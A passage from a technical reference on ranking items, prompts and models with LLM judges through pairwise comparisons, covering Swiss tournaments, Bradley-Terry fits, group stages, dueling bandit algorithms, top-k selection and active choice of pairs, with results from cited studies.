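A Swiss schedule has an advantage when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose again that there are 64 items and the judge is right 80% of the time. Six rounds take 192 comparisons, about as many as the best-of-three knockout. The best item has a 66% chance of winning at least five of its six matches, which puts it among the top seven. Those seven can then play each other in 21 more comparisons. Each of the 192 comparisons uses a different pair, so the schedule doesn't rely on the judge giving a different answer when it sees the same pair again. It still fails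 if the judge is biased against the best item whatever the opponent.

### Ranking by points or by a fitted model

The simplest way to rank items after a Swiss tournament is to count wins. To separate items with equal wins, chess organisers often use the Buchholz score, the sum of the opponents' wins. In the example above, answer 3 met 8, 4, 1 and 2, which have nine wins between them. Answer 4 met 6, 3, 5 and 1, which have ten. The Buchholz score therefore places 4 above 3, even though 3 beat 4. Answer 3 has the lower score because it was paired with the weakest answer in the first round.

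A Bradley-Terry fit uses the result of each match as well as the strength of the opponents. It needs a penalty on large scores here because answer 1 won every match. With a light penalty, the fit places answer 3 above answer 4 and ties answers 5 and 6, which had the same results against the same four opponents. With a penalty ten times as heavy, answer 4 is slightly ahead of answer 3.

The two approaches can differ considerably in a large field. *Ranking by pairwise comparisons for Swiss-system tournaments* (2015) compares the official places of national teams with their places in four versions of a fitted ranking. Chinese Taipei officially finished 119th but came 132nd in all four versions, while Wales officially finished 122nd but came between 108th and 111th. These differences are largest where many teams have similar records, so they matter little to someone who needs only the top few.

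A fit also works with unequal numbers of matches. In the later rounds of *SABER-Math*, some of the 150 documents may go unmatched because no new opponent is available, and a plain count of wins treats a missed match like a loss.

Points are good enough for choosing a shortlist, and they are easy to explain. The Bradley-Terry fit is better for placing items within the middle groups or estimating the gaps between them, but seven matches provide little evidence about one item. Even if the opponents' scores were known exactly, the standard error would be at least 0.76 on the Bradley-Terry scale, where a gap of 1 means the higher item wins 73% of the time. Standard reliability figures can hide this uncertainty, as schools found when they marked essays with Swiss-like pairings. A later section explains this problem.

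### Swiss tournaments between models

When whole models are compared, each match covers many prompts, so the result is much steadier. In *Auto-Arena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) paired each of nine models with four others of similar rank, with initial ranks based on scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. This takes 18 pairs instead of 36. Each pair debated 40 questions, for a total of 720 debates, and five LLM judges gave a verdict on each debate before and after a discussion. That comes to 7,200 judge calls, half as many as comparing all pairs would take.

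The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 91.7% with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on replies from anonymous models. A Spearman correlation of 100% means two rankings are identical. Zhao and colleagues found that the correlation fell to 86.7% without the debates and to 88.3% without the judges' discussion. These tests don't show whether the Swiss pairing reduced accuracy. Checking that would require playing the other 18 pairs.

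*PsychePass* (2026), which ranks models by their skill as therapists, found that four Swiss rounds gave a ranking "highly consistent" with the one from all pairs, at about half the cost. Four rounds would halve the number of matches for a pool of about nine models, so this is also a test on a small field. In *WATERFALL*, Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues (2026) use a model that can read images to judge recordings of trained agents. They run up to five rounds for ten candidates, which takes at most 25 matches instead of 45, a similarly modest saving. They rank candidates by points and break ties with the Buchholz score.

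### Adding a model with SWIM

Xu and colleagues designed a schedule for leaderboards that keep growing, called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM). It builds the ranking one model at a time:

1. Pick a model at random and place it in the ranked set, which is otherwise empty.
2. Pick a random newcomer from the models still waiting.
3. Count the s models already ranked, and set the number of opponents to log₂ s, rounded up, but at least one.
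4. Choose the first opponent at random from the ranked set, and have the judge compare the two models' replies to every instruction.
5. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the results so far, including the newcomer's.
6. Find the ranked model whose score is closest to the newcomer's, leaving out opponents it has already met. Run that match on every instruction and refit.
7. Repeat step 6 until the newcomer has met its full number of opponents, then add it to the ranked set.
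8. Return to step 2 until no models are waiting.

Adding a twenty-first model to a ranking of 20 takes five matches instead of 20. Xu and colleagues compare the method to binary search, but the first match narrows the new model's position the most. A win rate over 805 instructions against one opponent is enough to place the model roughly. The remaining matches refine its score against models of similar strength, where each verdict is most informative.

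Ranking 20 models from scratch takes 65 matches under these rules, compared with 190 for all pairs. With four judge calls per instruction, the paper's usual setting, this requires 209,300 calls instead of 611,800. Each new model plays at least one ranked model, so the results always link all the models on one scale. However, the number of matches per model varies, because a model added early may play only one match when it enters and gets more only when later models are paired with it.

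*Auto-Arena* adds new models in a similar way, and its example shows why one match isn't enough to rank them. Llama 3 70B first played Qwen 1.5, the model with the closest MMLU score, and won so clearly that its rating rose above GPT-4's. It then lost to GPT-4 and, after two more matches, settled in second place.

### What the 20-model test shows

The case for tournaments over a fixed baseline rests largely on a test of 20 models by Xu and colleagues. They used each model in turn as the baseline and ranked the others by their win rates against it. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. A round robin, which compares every pair, removes this dependence on one opponent.

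Using the Chatbot Arena ranking as the reference, they then compared AlpacaEval, which uses a single baseline, with a round robin scored by a Bradley-Terry fit. Length control is a statistical correction for the judge's preference for longer replies.

| Ranking | Spearman, no length control | Spearman, length control | Kendall, no length control | Kendall, length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, one baseline | 81.4% | 95.0% | 63.2% | 82.1% |
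| Round robin | 85.4% | 96.4% | 68.4% | 86.3% |

Kendall's correlation depends on how many pairs of models the two rankings put in opposite orders. With length control, the round-robin ranking disagreed with Chatbot Arena on 13 of the 190 pairs, and the single-baseline ranking disagreed with it on 17. Running ten times as many matches therefore corrected a net four pairs. Length control corrected 17 or 18 with either schedule, so someone with a limited budget should deal with the judge's preference for length first.

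The 96.4% figure is for the round robin. SWIM has no comparable figure because Xu and colleagues tested it separately and left out length control, since they considered the correction harder to interpret. They drew random subsets of the models and repeated the comparison 2,000 times. SWIM's correlation with Chatbot Arena was nearly identical to the round robin's, and both were higher than AlpacaEval's at every number of models. This is good evidence that SWIM preserves most of what a round robin provides.

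A leaderboard can also avoid a single baseline by reusing old matches. *JudgeArena* (2026) has an LLM judge decide 2,000 recorded battles that people had already voted on, covering 20 models, and fits ratings to the LLM's verdicts. This fixes the pairs in advance and takes far fewer comparisons than SWIM, which needs 52,325 for the same number of models. SWIM uses 805 instructions per match, so it measures each pair it plays very precisely, and the two methods therefore suit different purposes.

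### Group stages

Only one item advances from each knockout match. In a group stage, as in the football World Cup, several advance, so a good item can go through without winning its group. *TourRank* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies group stages to search results. The judge sees a group of documents and picks the most relevant ones, which go on to the next stage. The field shrinks from 100 documents to 50, 20, 10, 5 and then 2.

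Each document gets a point every time it advances. One tournament leaves two documents on five points, three on four, five on three, ten on two, 30 on one and 50 on none. These scores are too coarse for a ranking, so the program runs several tournaments and adds up the points. The tournaments are independent and can run in parallel, so the program waits for only five stages however many it runs.

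Chen and colleagues use the keyword search results to spread the documents evenly over the groups, so that strong candidates don't all meet at once. They then shuffle each group before showing it to the judge. This gives each new tournament a new document order, so even a nearly deterministic judge may answer differently.

One tournament sends the judge 185 documents (100 + 50 + 20 + 10 + 5), which takes about a dozen calls with groups of up to 20. RankGPT in the table is the usual listwise method with a sliding window of 20 documents. The judge is GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the scores are NDCG@10.

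| Method | Documents read per query | TREC DL 2019 | TREC DL 2020 | Average of eight BEIR collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, one order | 9,900 | 68.2 | 66.4 | – |
| RankGPT | 180 | 68.2 | 63.6 | 49.4 |
| One tournament | 185 | 66.2 | 63.7 | 47.7 |
| Two tournaments | 370 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 49.5 |
| Ten tournaments | 1,850 | 71.6 | 69.6 | 50.9 |

With the same amount of compute, a single tournament is no better than the sliding window, but repeating the tournament helps more than repeating the sliding window. Chen and colleagues found that the score of RankGPT, a sliding-window method, stopped improving after three successive passes, while the tournaments kept improving up to ten. Shuffling or reversing the starting order hardly affected the tournaments but made RankGPT much worse.

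A stronger judge narrows the difference. With GPT-4o mini, five tournaments scored 75.6 on TREC DL 2019, against 72.9 for RankGPT. On TREC DL 2020, RankGPT was slightly ahead, with 70.4 against 70.1, and required about a fifth as much reading.

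## Finding the best item or the top few with dueling bandits

A knockout tournament compares each matched pair once, however close the two items are. A dueling bandit algorithm chooses the next pair after every verdict, so it can compare a close pair as many times as the results require. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a mathematical problem about choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. In the dueling version, the program picks two items, i and j, and learns only which one won, not the payout of either. Most of the theory assumes that i beats j with a fixed probability pᵢⱼ and that comparisons are independent.

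This assumption holds fairly well for models and prompts, because each comparison can use a new user request, but not for single answers, because comparing the same two again mostly returns the same verdict. Bandits that track every pair's win rate are therefore much better suited to choosing among a few dozen models or prompts than among 100 answers to one question.

### Three meanings of "best"

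The Condorcet winner is the item that beats every other item more than half the time. The Copeland winner beats the largest number of other items, regardless of margin. The Borda winner has the highest average win rate against the others. In the table, each cell shows how often the model in the row beats the model in the column.

| | A | B | C | D | Models beaten | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
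| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 3 | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 90% | 90% | 2 | 75% |
| C | 45% | 10% | – | 60% | 1 | 38% |
| D | 45% | 10% | 40% | – | 0 | 32% |

A is the Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet winner is always the Copeland winner too. B is the Borda winner because it beats C and D by wide margins. If D instead beat A 55% of the time, there would be no Condorcet winner. A and B would tie as Copeland winners because each would beat two opponents, and B would still be the Borda winner.

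The Borda winner also depends on which other items are included. Without C and D, A would average 55% and B 45%. A Condorcet winner still wins when other items are removed, so it is the safer choice when the set of items is arbitrary. The Borda winner makes more sense when the set represents the alternatives that matter.

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, all three definitions pick the same item, because a higher score improves an item's chances against every opponent. Shan, Ai and Ren prove this for the Borda ranking in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026). They estimate a model's Borda score by comparing the model with opponents drawn at random from the whole field, which doesn't require fitting a statistical model. Their algorithm stops sampling a model once its status is clear but keeps it available as an opponent. Otherwise, the remaining models would face increasingly strong opponents,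 and their win rates would fall even if their quality stayed the same.

Condorcet winners seem to be common among whole systems. *Active Evaluation* (Mohankumar and Khapra, 2022) found one in each of 13 sets of human ratings of text-generating systems. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) found one in every set of human votes on AI models that it checked, even where the votes contained cycles. On tasks with images, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat all three, so the cycle didn't affect first place. An LLM judge's verdicts might not follow this pattern, especially when it compares nearly identical prompts.

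### Low regret and few calls

Mohankumar and Khapra note that most earlier experiments on dueling bandits compared the ranking methods of search engines. If such a test runs on live traffic, each comparison that involves a poor method gives real users worse search results. Researchers call this loss "regret". A common way to calculate it is to subtract 50% from the best item's win rate against each of the two compared items, then average the results. In the table above, comparing C with D has a regret of 5 percentage points, because A beats each of them 55% of the time.

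An algorithm that minimises regret gradually comes to compare only the best items, and some versions end up comparing the apparent winner with itself. Comparing an item with itself protects users but provides no new information. When an LLM judge runs offline, comparing two bad items harms nobody, so only the number of calls matters. The developer can either fix a budget and aim for the most reliable choice within it, or fix an acceptable chance of error and minimise the number of calls.

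The next three algorithms come from research on regret. They can still find the best item with few calls because they soon compare mostly plausible winners, but the program should never use a call to compare an item with itself.

### RUCB, RMED and double Thompson sampling

RUCB stands for relative upper confidence bound. For each pair, it calculates the highest win rate that is still plausible:

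$$u_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{n_{ij}} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{n_{ij}}}$$

Here wᵢⱼ is the number of times i has beaten j, nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between them, and t is the number of comparisons so far across all pairs. A larger α makes the algorithm more cautious. Each round then has four steps:

1. List the items whose upper bound is at least 0.5 against every opponent. Only these could still be the Condorcet winner.
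2. Pick one of them.
3. Choose the opponent with the highest upper bound for beating it.
4. Have the judge compare the two on a new request, and update the counts.

With α = 0.51 and t = 1,000, an opponent that has won 3 of 10 comparisons has an upper bound of 0.30 + 0.59 = 0.89, so it could still be the better item. If it has won 30 of 100, the bound is 0.30 + 0.19 = 0.49, and the algorithm rules it out. Ruling out an opponent that keeps winning 30% of the time takes about 88 comparisons, but ruling out one that wins 45% takes about 1,500. Most comparisons therefore involve the closest rivals. The bound rises slowly with t, so an item ruled out after an unlucky start can return. If its record is still 30 of 100 when t reaches 10,000, its bound is 0.52 and the algorithm considers it again.

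RMED, short for relative minimum empirical divergence, adds up the evidence against each item. It considers only the opponents to which item i is losing:

$$I_i = \sum_{j:\ \hat p_{ij} < 0.5} n_{ij}\; d(\hat p_{ij},\, 0.5), \qquad d(p,\,0.5) = p \ln (2p) + (1-p)\ln(2(1-p))$$

The hat marks an observed win rate. The function d, a form of Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the results fit an even match. A record of 3 wins in 10 adds 0.82 to the total, which means that record is e^−0.82 = 0.44 times as likely with an even match as with a true win rate of 30%. A record of 30 wins in 100 adds 8.2, and the ratio falls to about 0.0003.

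The item with the smallest total is the current favourite. RMED keeps any other item as a candidate while its total exceeds the favourite's by no more than ln t plus an allowance that grows with the number of items. It compares each candidate with the opponent that seems most likely to beat it.

RMED can rule out an item sooner than RUCB because it adds up the evidence across opponents. Suppose an item has won 6 of 20 comparisons against each of six opponents, and t is 1,000. RUCB computes a separate upper bound for each pair, and all six are 0.72, so the item stays in. RMED adds the six losing records together and gets 9.9, which is enough to drop the item at the usual settings.

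Double Thompson sampling uses random draws. It describes its uncertainty about each pair with a beta distribution, a curve over possible win rates that narrows as results accumulate. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, set out each round as follows:

1. For each item, count the opponents it could still beat according to its upper bounds, and keep the items with the highest count.
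2. Draw a random win rate for each of their pairs from its distribution, and choose the item that beats the most opponents in this draw.
3. List the opponents that this item has not yet clearly beaten, meaning those against which its lower bound is at most 0.5.
4. Draw new win rates for these opponents, and choose the one with the highest drawn chance of beating the item.
5. Have the judge compare the two, and update the counts.

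For an opponent with 3 wins in 10, the drawn win rate is above 0.5 about 11% of the time, so the algorithm tests it occasionally. For one with 30 wins in 100, this happens less than once in 30,000 draws. The method looks for a Copeland winner, so its guarantees, unlike those for RUCB and RMED, don't require any item to beat all the others.

All three algorithms learn a separate win rate for each pair, which means 4,950 win rates for 100 items. *DUEL-EVOLVE* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead learns one Bradley-Terry score per item. It fits the scores to all results so far, with a penalty on large values, and calculates each score's uncertainty. It then draws a random score for every item from its range of uncertainty and pairs the items with the highest draws. It drops any item whose upper bound lies below the best item's lower bound. Because a result against one opponent affects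 an item's standing against all of them, this method suits single answers better, since they can meet many opponents once each.

Karlekar and colleagues use it to improve an LLM's answers. The same LLM writes new candidates and judges them. They report 94% accuracy on MathBench, a set of mathematics questions, 20 percentage points above the strongest baseline. The result reflects the whole cycle of writing and judging, so it doesn't show how many calls the choice of pairs saved.

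### How many human ratings the algorithms saved

The best-known figure for the savings comes from Mohankumar and Khapra's 2022 study. They ran 13 dueling-bandit algorithms on 13 datasets in which people had compared the output of 7 to 28 systems for translation, summarisation and similar tasks. They counted how many comparisons each algorithm needed to name the best system in at least 190 of 200 runs. The RMED algorithm needed 80% fewer than uniform sampling, which spreads comparisons evenly over all pairs.

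The table shows five of the datasets. The knockout repeats each match until the winner is clear.

| Dataset | Systems | Uniform | RMED | RUCB | Double Thompson sampling | Knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish–English translation, 2015 | 14 | 2,837 | 1,707 | 1,655 | 4,850 | 5,104 |
| German–English translation, 2016 | 10 | 3,032 | 864 | 1,636 | 4,654 | 3,444 |
| Summaries of online posts | 11 | 5,893 | 1,162 | 1,647 | 1,354 | 4,953 |
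| Text from structured data | 16 | 65,739 | 3,753 | 10,924 | 19,940 | 7,708 |
| Paraphrases | 28 | 825,211 | 24,132 | 41,149 | 170,467 | 17,418 |

The 80% is an average of savings that range from 40% for Finnish–English translation to 97% for paraphrases. The knockout needed fewer comparisons than RMED on three of the 13 datasets, including the one with the most systems, and double Thompson sampling did worse than uniform sampling on three of the 13. Mohankumar and Khapra also varied the number of paraphrase systems. The number of comparisons RMED needed grew in proportion to the number of systems, while uniform sampling's grew with its square, so a saving measured with 28 systems won't carry over to five.

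The reduction in comparisons is likely to be smaller in practice. Some of the uniform totals exceed the number of ratings in the dataset (825,211 against 151,148 for paraphrases), so the simulation must have reused ratings. Uniform sampling without a fitted model is also a weaker baseline than a random design with a Bradley-Terry fit. The counts also rely on knowing the true winner. Someone running RMED on new systems can't see when it has settled on that winner, so they will usually run it for longer to be sure.

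Mohankumar and Khapra then used an automatic metric to decide the clear comparisons and asked people only about the uncertain ones. They also used the metric to remove weak systems before anyone rated them. With a metric trained for each task, this reduced the number of human ratings RMED needed by another 89% on average across 12 datasets. A cheap LLM judge could similarly handle the easy pairs and leave the rest to an expensive one, but the cheap judge has to be good enough. On one grammar-correction dataset, using a metric trained on translations increased the number of human ratings needed from 9,364 to 9,995. On the summaries, every metric did worse than guessing, so Mohankumar and Khapra left that dataset out.

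### Choosing prompts with an LLM judge

Wu and colleagues used an LLM judge to find the best prompt for a task without an answer key. Their Prompt Duel Optimizer starts with 20 or 50 candidate prompts. For each comparison, a model follows two of the prompts on the same input, and the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, sees the two outputs in random order and picks the better one. At set intervals, the optimizer removes the weakest prompts and adds rewritten versions of the strongest. If several prompts tie on the Copeland count, it chooses the one with the highest average win rate.

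Each selection method received the same number of judge calls on four kinds of search question, and the resulting prompts were scored from 1 to 5. After 15 rounds, the average scores were 4.41 for double Thompson sampling, 4.37 for RMED, 4.34 for RUCB and 4.31 for random pairs. These gaps are small, but double Thompson sampling had already reached about 4.31 after five rounds, so it matched random selection's final score with about a third of the calls. This comparison is rough because the set of prompts changes between rounds.

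Double Thompson sampling did better than RMED here, the reverse of Mohankumar and Khapra's result. Wu and colleagues suggest that when the run is short and many prompts are hard to tell apart, RUCB and RMED use too many calls on resolving near ties. The scoring also differs. Mohankumar and Khapra's measure requires the exact winner in 95% of runs, so a close second counts as a miss, whereas in Wu and colleagues' test a prompt nearly as good as the best scores nearly as high. Wu and colleagues' test is therefore more relevant to a developer who only needs a good prompt.

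A better choice of pairs can't correct a poor judge. In one experiment, the optimizer searched for the most accurate of 20 prompts for reasoning tasks. With a judge that always preferred the more accurate prompt, the optimizer found the best one by the fourth round. On a geometry task, when two prompts gave different answers, Llama 3.3 picked the correct answer only 59% of the time, and the optimizer's choice stayed between sixth and eighth place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 87% of the same pairs, and the optimizer found better prompts with it in the same number of calls.

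When both prompts led to the same answer, the judge compared their reasoning instead, which was less reliable. Wu and colleagues therefore tried recording 0.7 of a win for the winner and 0.3 for the loser. The total was still one comparison, but the algorithm drew conclusions more slowly and generally made better choices. Any dueling bandit that uses win counts could discount less reliable verdicts this way.

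### When the compared models have different prices

Comparing a large model with a small one costs more than comparing two small ones, because someone has to pay for the replies. Gharat and colleagues give each model i a price cᵢ, so that a comparison of i and j costs cᵢ + cⱼ, and look for the Condorcet winner at the lowest total cost. Their method belongs to a family called track-and-stop:

1. Compare every pair once.
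2. For each model other than the apparent best, find the opponent that provides the most evidence against it per unit of cost. This is the opponent with the highest d(p, 0.5)/(cᵢ + cⱼ) among those that beat it.
3. From these values, calculate the share of comparisons that each pair should receive.
4. If some pair has had fewer than √t comparisons, choose the one with the fewest. Otherwise choose the pair that is furthest behind its target share.
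5. Stop when the evidence for the leading model over every alternative passes a threshold, which depends on the acceptable chance of error. Until then, return to step 2.

The evidence in step 5 is the same sum that RMED uses. The algorithm stops when every other model's sum exceeds the leader's by more than the threshold.

In the paper's three-model example, the best choice of pairs depends on the models' prices. Model 1 beats model 2 in 63% of comparisons and model 3 in 65%, while model 2 beats model 3 in 60%. With equal prices, it is best to compare model 1 with each of the others. If model 1 costs four times as much as the others, it is cheaper to rule out model 3 by comparing it with model 2, since a model that loses to any other can't be the Condorcet winner. By the paper's formula, this plan takes 54% more comparisons but costs 4% less. If model 1 costs 19 times as much, the saving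 is 33%.

The savings were small with real prices. On four sets of win rates from Chatbot Arena votes, the method cost 2.4% to 5.9% less than a version that ignored prices, and the uncertainty ranges of the two versions overlapped. Switching to a stopping rule based on confidence intervals, while choosing pairs the same way, cut the cost by a further 40 to 48% on three of the datasets and 4% on the fourth. All these runs allowed only a one in ten billion chance of error, so a developer who accepts a 5% chance would spend far less.

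The simulated verdicts came from human win rates, and the prices cover only the compared models. An LLM judge adds roughly the same charge to every comparison, so the relative difference in cost between pairs is smaller. If the program stores each model's reply to each request, later comparisons of those replies cost only the judge call. Price-aware selection is therefore mainly worth considering when one candidate is far more expensive than the rest and its replies can't be reused.

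A stopping threshold like this one supports only the claim about which model is best. A developer who wants to publish a full ranking needs a different rule, which a later section covers.

### Mohajer's algorithm for the top ten

Search applications usually need several good items in order. Soheil Mohajer and colleagues published an algorithm for this in 2017 that combines small knockouts with a heap, the tree that heapsort uses. To find the best k items, it works as follows:

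1. Divide the items into k groups and hold a knockout in each.
2. Arrange the k group winners in a heap, which brings the best one to the top.
3. Take the top item as the next place in the ranking.
4. Find the best remaining item in that item's group, put it in the heap, and return to step 3 until k places are filled.

In the running example, finding the best two of the eight answers takes two groups, (5, 2, 7, 1) and (8, 3, 6, 4). Answers 1 and 3 win their groups after three matches each, and 1 then beats 3 to take first place. The second-best answer in the first group must have lost to answer 1, so it is either 7 or 2. Answer 2 beats 7, then beats 3 to take second place. The total is nine comparisons, the same as for the knockout with a playoff.

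The advantage over heapsort appears with longer lists. For the top ten of 100 documents, ten knockouts take 90 comparisons, and first place is settled after roughly 100 in total. Heapsort needs about 190 to settle first place. After that, both methods need about ten comparisons for each further place.

Figueiredo Paschmann and colleagues tested this algorithm in 2026. It is the active ranker in the earlier table on display order. The next table shows its NDCG@10 scores over a wider range of budgets on the two TREC DL web search collections, with Flan-T5-XL as the judge and two calls per pair. The original BM25 order scored 49.3. The rows for Mohajer's algorithm and the anchor method include a bubble sort of the final ten.

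| Method | 100 calls | 150 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 450 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 49.3 | 49.3 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 60.5 |
| Heapsort | 6.8 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 23.0 | 54.3 | 62.8 | 68.2 |
| Quicksort | 55.9 | 55.9 | 55.9 | 56.2 | 56.4 | 56.6 | 56.7 |
| Anchor method | 49.3 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Mohajer's algorithm | 30.1 | 30.1 | 62.3 | 66.1 | 66.8 | 67.0 | 67.0 |

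At 300 calls, which cover 150 pairs, Mohajer's algorithm scored 66.1 and the best sort scored 56.4. At 100 and 150 calls, it scored well below quicksort and bubble sort because it hadn't finished its knockouts. Its score of 30.1 was lower than that of the keyword ranking it started from, so a program that might run out of calls this early should return the original order instead. At 500 calls, heapsort scored 1.2 points higher than Mohajer's algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant.

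With one call per pair in random order, Mohajer's algorithm led even at 100 calls, with 61.4 against 55.9 for bubble sort, but its lead didn't last as long. It was about two points ahead of heapsort at 250 calls, and the two did not differ significantly from 300 calls on. The algorithm is therefore most useful to developers who can make about 100 to 250 comparisons, while those who can make 300 might as well use heapsort.

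Two details weaken the case that active learning beat sorting here. As Mohankumar and Khapra describe the knockouts in Mohajer's original design, each match repeats the comparison until the winner is reliable. The 2026 test used one recorded verdict per match, so the algorithm had no estimate of uncertainty to act on. It was in effect another sorting method, with a better order of comparisons for a short list.

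The quicksort in the test also seems to have sorted all 100 documents. When allowed to finish, it used 1,669 calls per query, or about 835 pairs. A quicksort that ignores everything below the top ten needs only about 250 pairs. That version, or inserting documents one at a time into a running top ten, would have been a stronger competitor at 300 calls.

### Results without a cap on calls

Figueiredo Paschmann and colleagues also ran each method to completion on seven collections. In the table, the sorts compared each pair in both orders, while the other methods compared each pair once, in random order. Mohajer's algorithm is shown without the final bubble sort.

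| Method, with Flan-T5-XL | Calls per query | COVID-19 research | Touché | SciFact | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order | 0 | 59.5 | 44.2 | 67.9 | 49.0 |
| Bubble sort, ten passes | 941 | 74.8 | 42.8 | 71.3 | 60.4 |
| Heapsort | 1,409 | 78.2 | 28.4 | 70.6 | 59.0 |
| Quicksort | 1,669 | 77.2 | 25.8 | 61.4 | 56.8 |
| Anchor method | 184 | 71.3 | 38.8 | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| Mohajer's algorithm | 232 | 77.6 | 27.2 | 62.8 | 56.8 |

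Mohajer's algorithm matched quicksort's average score with a seventh of the calls, but bubble sort scored higher on four of the seven collections. On Touché and SciFact, both quicksort and Mohajer's algorithm produced a worse ranking than the keyword search. Bubble sort did better on both collections, again because it keeps more of the keyword order.

Touché has a large effect on the averages. Without it, heapsort averages 64.1, bubble sort 63.3 and Mohajer's algorithm 61.7, so Mohajer's algorithm scores about 1.6 points below bubble sort with a quarter of the calls. The result was similar with a somewhat newer judge, Qwen3-4B, on the two web search collections, where Mohajer's algorithm averaged 68.2 with 232 calls and heapsort 69.9 with 1,383. The gap was larger with Flan-T5-L, a smaller and weaker judge. Mohajer's algorithm scored 50.2 on the seven collections, against 56.1 for bubble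 sort. A weak judge can easily eliminate a good document when each match gets only one verdict.

### Starting from anchors

The anchor method in these tables starts from the keyword ranking, keeping only the top 30 documents and using five of them as anchors. The judge compares the other documents with every anchor, and the algorithm selects the best ten from the results. These ten are unordered, so a bubble sort then ranks them. The underlying theory, from 2022, guarantees a set that is probably approximately correct, meaning that with high probability every selected item is close to good enough. One odd result matters less than in the single-baseline design from the start of this reference, because the judge compares each document with several others.

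It needs only 184 calls in random order, and all the comparisons with the anchors can run in parallel. On SciFact it scored 68.6, nearly six points more than Mohajer's algorithm, and on Touché it was more than 11 points ahead. On the web search collections it was about eight points behind, partly because a relevant document below thirtieth place can't enter the ranking. Figueiredo Paschmann and colleagues didn't test pools of other sizes. The method is a reasonable choice when a trial on a few queries shows that the first ranking places most good documents near the top.

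### Asking for more than ten

The advantage of Mohajer's algorithm over bubble sort shrinks as k grows. Figueiredo Paschmann and colleagues varied k from 10 to 50 on the web search collections, with one call per pair in random order, and measured NDCG over the first k ranks. At 500 calls, Mohajer's algorithm still scored more than two points higher than bubble sort for the top 10 and top 20, but the two were almost level for the top 30. Bubble sort overtook it at 400 calls for the top 40 and at 350 for the top 50.

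## Choosing pairs to sharpen every item's score

A dueling bandit uses most of its calls on the leading items and leaves the rest poorly measured. This works for finding a winner, but scoring every item with a known margin of error requires spreading the calls differently.

Most methods for this goal repeat the same loop:

1. Fit a model to all the verdicts so far, which gives each item a score and shows how uncertain the scores are.
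2. For every pair the judge could see next, predict how much one more comparison would reduce the uncertainty.
3. Choose the pair with the largest predicted reduction, or draw a pair at random with better odds for the more useful ones.
4. Ask the judge, add the verdict to the data and return to step 1 until the budget runs out.

The methods in this section differ mainly in how they carry out step 2. Maystre and Grossglauser's repeated sorting skips that step and still produces a similar mix of pairs.

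### Four ways to value a comparison

A Bradley-Terry fit comes with an information matrix, which adds up what all the comparisons so far reveal about the scores:

$$M = \sum_t p_t(1-p_t)\, x_t x_t^{\mathsf T}$$

The vector xₜ has one entry per item, with +1 for the first item in comparison t, −1 for the second and 0 for the others. Because only differences between scores matter, M has no inverse until we fix one score at zero or add a small penalty. Its inverse, C, then approximates the variances and covariances of the scores.

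The three answers from the start of this reference make a small test case. A beat B in three comparisons out of four, B beat C in three out of four, and the judge never compared A with C. The fitted scores are 2.2, 1.1 and 0. We have one judge call left and must choose which pair to compare.

**Closest scores.** The simplest criterion picks the pair with the smallest gap:

$$\arg\min_{i,j}\; |\hat s_i - \hat s_j|$$

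It chooses A–B or B–C, which are both 1.1 apart. It takes almost no computation but ignores how often the judge has already compared a pair, so it can keep choosing neighbours whose gap is already well measured.

**Largest variance of the score difference.** This criterion looks for the gap that the data leave most uncertain:

$$\arg\max_{i,j}\; \left( C_{ii} + C_{jj} - 2C_{ij} \right)$$

Four comparisons at 75% give 4 × 0.1875 = 0.75 units of information, so the variance of the A–B gap is 1/0.75 = 1.33. Variances add along the chain from A to C, giving 2.67, so the criterion selects A–C. The criterion is good at finding gaps that are poorly estimated, but it will also use calls on pairs whose outcome is almost certain.

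**D-optimality.** Here the program chooses the pair that most increases the determinant of M. The larger the determinant, the smaller the region of score combinations that fit the data. One more comparison multiplies it by a simple factor:

$$\det(M_{\text{new}}) = \det(M)\,\left[\,1 + p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\left(C_{ii}+C_{jj}-2C_{ij}\right)\right]$$

The best pair therefore has both an outcome that is hard to predict and an uncertain score gap. The product inside the brackets is 0.1875 × 1.33 = 0.25 for A–B and 0.09 × 2.67 = 0.24 for A–C, so A–B (or B–C) is slightly better under D-optimality.

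**Expected information gain.** The program works out how the scores' probability distribution would look after each possible verdict, measures how far it would move from the current one, and weights the two results by how likely the verdicts are:

$$I_{ij} = P(i \text{ beats } j)\, D_{KL}(\text{after } i \text{ wins} \,\|\, \text{now}) + P(j \text{ beats } i)\, D_{KL}(\text{after } j \text{ wins} \,\|\, \text{now})$$

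D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. In the example, the gain is 0.12 for A–C and 0.10 for A–B, so this criterion chooses A–C after all. The fitted scores give A a 90% chance of beating C, but the gap between their scores is so uncertain that the chance averaged over all plausible gaps is only 82%, which makes the verdict less predictable than D-optimality assumes.

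| Pair | Gap | Variance of the gap | D-optimality product | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B or B–C | 1.1 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| A–C | 2.2 | 2.67 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

With more data, the last two criteria usually select the same pairs, because the chances become well known. D-optimality is easier to program and needs only one matrix inversion per step, which for 100 items is trivial compared with a judge call.

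### How much there is to save

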